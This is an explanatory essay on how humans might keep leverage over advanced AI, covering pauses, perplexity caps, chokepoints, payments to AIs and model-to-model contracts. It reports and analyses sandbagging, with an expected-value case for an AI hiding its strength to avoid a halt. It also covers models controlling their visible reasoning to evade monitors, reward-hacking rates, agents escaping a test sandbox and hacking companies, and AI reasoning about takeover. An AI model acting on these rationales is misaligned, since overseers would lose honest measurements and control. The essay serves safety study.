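An AI that cared enough about people would need no device, because humans could expect good terms later. Moderate care, however, can make matters worse. It improves what humans get now, but the same care counts for less once the AI can do more with each unit of resources, so humans have more to lose by continuing. In Mohseni's worked example, humans halt wastefully in most of the possible later situations when the AI doesn't care about them, and in even more when it cares moderately. The wasteful halts disappear only when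 its care is close to the maximum.

### Agreeing to stop together

Mohseni treats humans as a single party that can halt. In practice, several companies and governments would have to stop, and each would gain by continuing while the others paused. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause, becoming the first leading AI company to do so.

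On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree to limit how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). If such limits kept AI from getting too far ahead, humans would keep some leverage and would not have to rely entirely on its goodwill.

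Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he doubted that perplexity could serve as a limit by itself. It measures only *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, *reinforcement learning*, developers reward the model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. Kaplan compared the pretraining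 loss of several OpenAI models, the quantity that perplexity expresses, with their scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese account of his reply, gives these figures:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
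| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also argued that a company could make its score look worse without making its model weaker. A limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of giving models the wrong aims. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Kaplan would also track what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

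In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) illustrate how a company could cheat on such a limit. A very capable model could avoid the letter Z entirely, which would make its perplexity infinite. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might struggle to say whether a subtler change in training was cheating. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance.

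Capping perplexity might not slow progress by much. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download and found that capability scores rose about half as fast among models with the same perplexity as they did for the best such models overall. Ivanov doubts anyone can assume the same is true of the leading companies' models, but if it is, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

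A limit could also make breaking it more dangerous, because researchers would keep finding better methods that the limit stopped them from using, and a company that broke it could then catch up very quickly. In the earlier examples, a shift in power could lead to war when it happened suddenly rather than gradually. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict the search for better methods too. They add that almost every way of slowing AI lets some unused progress build up, and that a delay is still worthwhile if the time gained matters more than the faster progress afterward.

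Some companies have already slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September, at what it called "a real competitive cost". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would start pretraining its next flagship model at least six weeks late. He argued that only a law could make everyone comply, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A national law can hold companies to a limit while the government is stronger than they are and wants to enforce it. It does not bind rival governments, which would have to rely on treaties or threats of sabotage to restrain each other.

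### An AI that hides its strength

Any limit tied to an AI's ability requires someone to measure that ability, and an AI that expects people to stop it if it scores too high has a reason to do badly on purpose, or *sandbag*. Suppose being allowed to continue is worth 10 to an AI, and evaluators catch 30% of the AIs that hide their ability. Hiding is then worth 7 on average, so the AI hides unless the drawbacks of hiding outweigh that. If evaluators caught 95%, hiding would be worth only 0.5.

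Mohseni shows that every highly capable AI hides when hiding is worthwhile, whatever it thinks of humans. Even an AI that cares about people hides if it values being allowed to continue. Humans then can't tell from a low score whether the AI is dangerous, and hiding is not evidence of bad aims. Mohseni assumes that highly capable AIs are fairly rare, since humans would otherwise halt even those that scored badly.

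Researchers can already get language models to underperform deliberately on ability tests. According to IT之家, Kaplan reported that Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, is better than earlier ones at controlling what it writes in its visible reasoning when told to. Monitors often rely on that reasoning to tell what a model is doing.

Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt on ability alone. If a capable AI could continue once people had verified its aims, an AI with good aims would have less reason to hide its abilities, though this would require reliable verification. He also recommends tracking how much of what AI systems need, such as labour, chips and power, still comes from humans. An AI would probably find this dependence harder to disguise than a test score, because people can see who runs the factories and power stations.

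### Who holds the chokepoint

Humans have leverage over AI while they control something it cannot do without, and chips are the usual candidate. Mohseni asks which humans would have that leverage. Suppose an AI gains 30 from a supply of chips, and two identical groups of people could each provide all of it. If one group asks for 20, the other can ask for 19, and they undercut each other until neither does better than it would without a deal. This happens no matter how badly the AI needs the chips.

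The suppliers can avoid this by selling jointly, as the German towns did when they boycotted Bruges together. But an AI could tempt one supplier to break ranks by offering it special terms, as Bruges did with Cologne. A single owner would not have this problem. In an example that Mohseni computes, a small group that controls what the AI depends on stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent, even if the AI cares about nobody. Everyone else needs the AI to care a great deal, and needs this long before the AI is nearly independent.

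Average figures could rise even as most people become worse off. If one person in a hundred goes from 10 to 1,000 while the other ninety-nine fall from 10 to 5, the average rises to about 15. Whether most people do well depends on how the owners of the chokepoint treat them, so the original question about AI becomes a question about those owners. Spreading control widely weakens the suppliers unless they can act together, while concentrating it creates another dominant party. A government that answered to voters might hold the chokepoint on everyone's behalf, but voters would need a way to keep it accountable once AI had made their work unnecessary.

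The leverage also ends when AI no longer needs the supply. In Mohseni's account, that happens once robots can run every step of making computers.

### Paying AIs to cooperate

Humans could also try to buy the help of AI systems whose aims conflict with theirs. Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the legal rights they need to trade. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, an online proposal, would instead reward AI systems for not helping a takeover. Humans would pay them after the danger had passed, when humans could check which systems had cooperated and could easily afford to be generous. A system that admitted its aims conflicted with human aims would also get something immediately, such as computing power in a secure environment or a donation to a cause it cared about, but nothing it could use to seize power.

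Developers could not get honest admissions by training alone, because rewarding a model for confessing to bad aims would teach it to confess whether or not it had any.

Whether payment works depends on what the AI expects. Suppose a takeover by other AIs is worth 100 to it, payment from humans is worth 20, and it gets nothing if it defects and humans win anyway:

| The AI's situation | Humans' chance of winning if it defects | Humans' chance if it cooperates | Defecting is worth | Cooperating is worth |
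|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can make little difference | 50% | 55% | 50 | 56 |
| It can make a large difference | 50% | 80% | 50 | 36 |
| Humans will probably lose | 5% | 10% | 95 | 92 |

Payment therefore persuades an AI that can't do much to change the outcome and thinks humans have a good chance of preventing a takeover. These conditions are most likely to hold while humans still have the upper hand. An AI with modest wishes that humans could fully satisfy would value payment as much as a takeover, so it would cooperate in all three cases.

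Humans could also make takeover less attractive by training each generation of AI so that any unintended aims it had would differ from the last generation's. In the second row, if the AI valued a takeover by unfamiliar successors at only 30, cooperating would be worth 22 and defecting 15.

The AI would have to trust humans to pay. Once humans had won, the AI would be the weaker side, and they might see little reason to pay for whatever strange things it wanted. The proposal gives three reasons they might keep their word anyway. Paying would cost them very little by then, many of the people who made the promise would still be alive, and they would have a moral duty to keep it. The proposal also suggests setting money aside now, publishing the promise where AI systems will read it, and promptly paying the first systems that admit to bad aims. In Cebul's experiment, a record of keeping agreements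 made a strong side's assurances more believable.

The author also expects AI systems that surpass humans to make deals with one another more easily, and thinks alignment matters at least a hundred times more than these payments. The deal would not restrain later, stronger systems, so the payments' lasting benefit would be the safety research that the paid systems had done.

### Contracts between unequal agents

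Experiments with language models show how an enforceable contract can help the weaker side. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), two copies of the same model play a game on a four-by-four board. Each tries to get from one corner to the opposite one, giving up a chip of the matching colour for every square. One player has mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. Reaching the goal is worth 20 points and each leftover chip is worth 5, but a player who doesn't reach it scores nothing.

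The experiment tested six models on 80 boards. On 40 of these, the red player could reach the goal alone but the blue player needed help. Without a deal, red would score 70 and blue nothing. Both could gain by cooperating. If blue paid for two of red's moves and red paid for one of blue's, red would finish with 75 and blue with 65.

The players could promise to pay for each other's moves, but nothing enforced these promises. On average they failed to keep 32% of them, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models. There was no unequal board on which both players did better than they would have without interacting.

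In another version, the players first negotiated a contract listing squares they would pay for, and the game's software then made the payments automatically. A player that could not pay as agreed scored zero. On the unequal boards, this raised the weaker player's average score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 79% of the time with coded contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with contracts in ordinary language that a judge model had to interpret. The models often took a vague agreement as a reason not to make the further trades they needed.

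The stronger player's modest results may reflect a lack of skill more than a sense of fairness. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models may have settled for balanced terms because they didn't see how to turn a contract over squares to their advantage. When the players negotiated over points instead, the agreements on unequal boards were often lopsided. Stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it offers gained an average of 7.4 more points than they gave away. A more capable agent would be better at finding such advantages in any kind of contract.

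The contracts also worked because neither player could interfere with the software that enforced them, which a dominant party might be able to do. The experiment therefore supports making contracts before one side gains that ability, but it cannot show whether they would survive afterwards. The models played only against copies of themselves and met only once, so they had no reputation to protect.

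### Putting the norm inside

Mohseni argues that institutions cannot replace alignment. Once humans had lost their leverage, a law could protect them only if another AI enforced it or the powerful AI had an internal constraint against breaking it. In the first case, the protection would depend on whether the enforcing AI cared about humans. An AI that cared about keeping its promises would have an internal constraint and would not need an enforcer.

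Developers already try to instill cooperative norms through training. Kaplan describes the reinforcement learning stage as teaching models, among other things, to be helpful, honest and harmless. Developers can also choose which models to copy, much as farmers choose which animals to breed. Mohseni observes that some very unequal partnerships in nature last because the stronger partner controls how the weaker one reproduces. If an AI gained that control over people, they would be in the position of domesticated animals.

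How well training instils a norm varies widely. One sign of failure is *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to pass a test without doing the task. On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published how often models did this when given the chance. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time. Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë* reports rates of 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

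The low rates show that developers can greatly reduce cheating in the situations they test. An agent with ten chances to cheat each day would still cheat about once every twelve days at 0.8%, and every two or three days at 4.1%. Gray Swan thinks developers should aim for very nearly zero, and says that models often learn to cheat during training, when developers reward them for passing a flawed check. Training meant to teach a norm can therefore teach a model to get around it.

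A model may keep one norm while breaking another. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Yet the agents declined to manipulate people into helping them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Fear of punishment doesn't easily explain this, since they were already breaking into computers. Training may have made them reluctant to manipulate people, or they may not have needed to.

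Larger models may also be easier to align. On Anthropic's automated tests for misalignment, the small Haiku 5.5 model scored 3.19 and the much larger Claude Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, where lower is better, according to IT之家. Kaplan cautioned that models have also become better at recognising when someone is testing them. A model that behaves well to avoid being retrained may get the same score as one that cares about behaving well.

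Developers could look for the difference inside the model or test it in situations where it believes nobody is watching. If they find that training has failed, they can try again, but only while the model cannot stop them.
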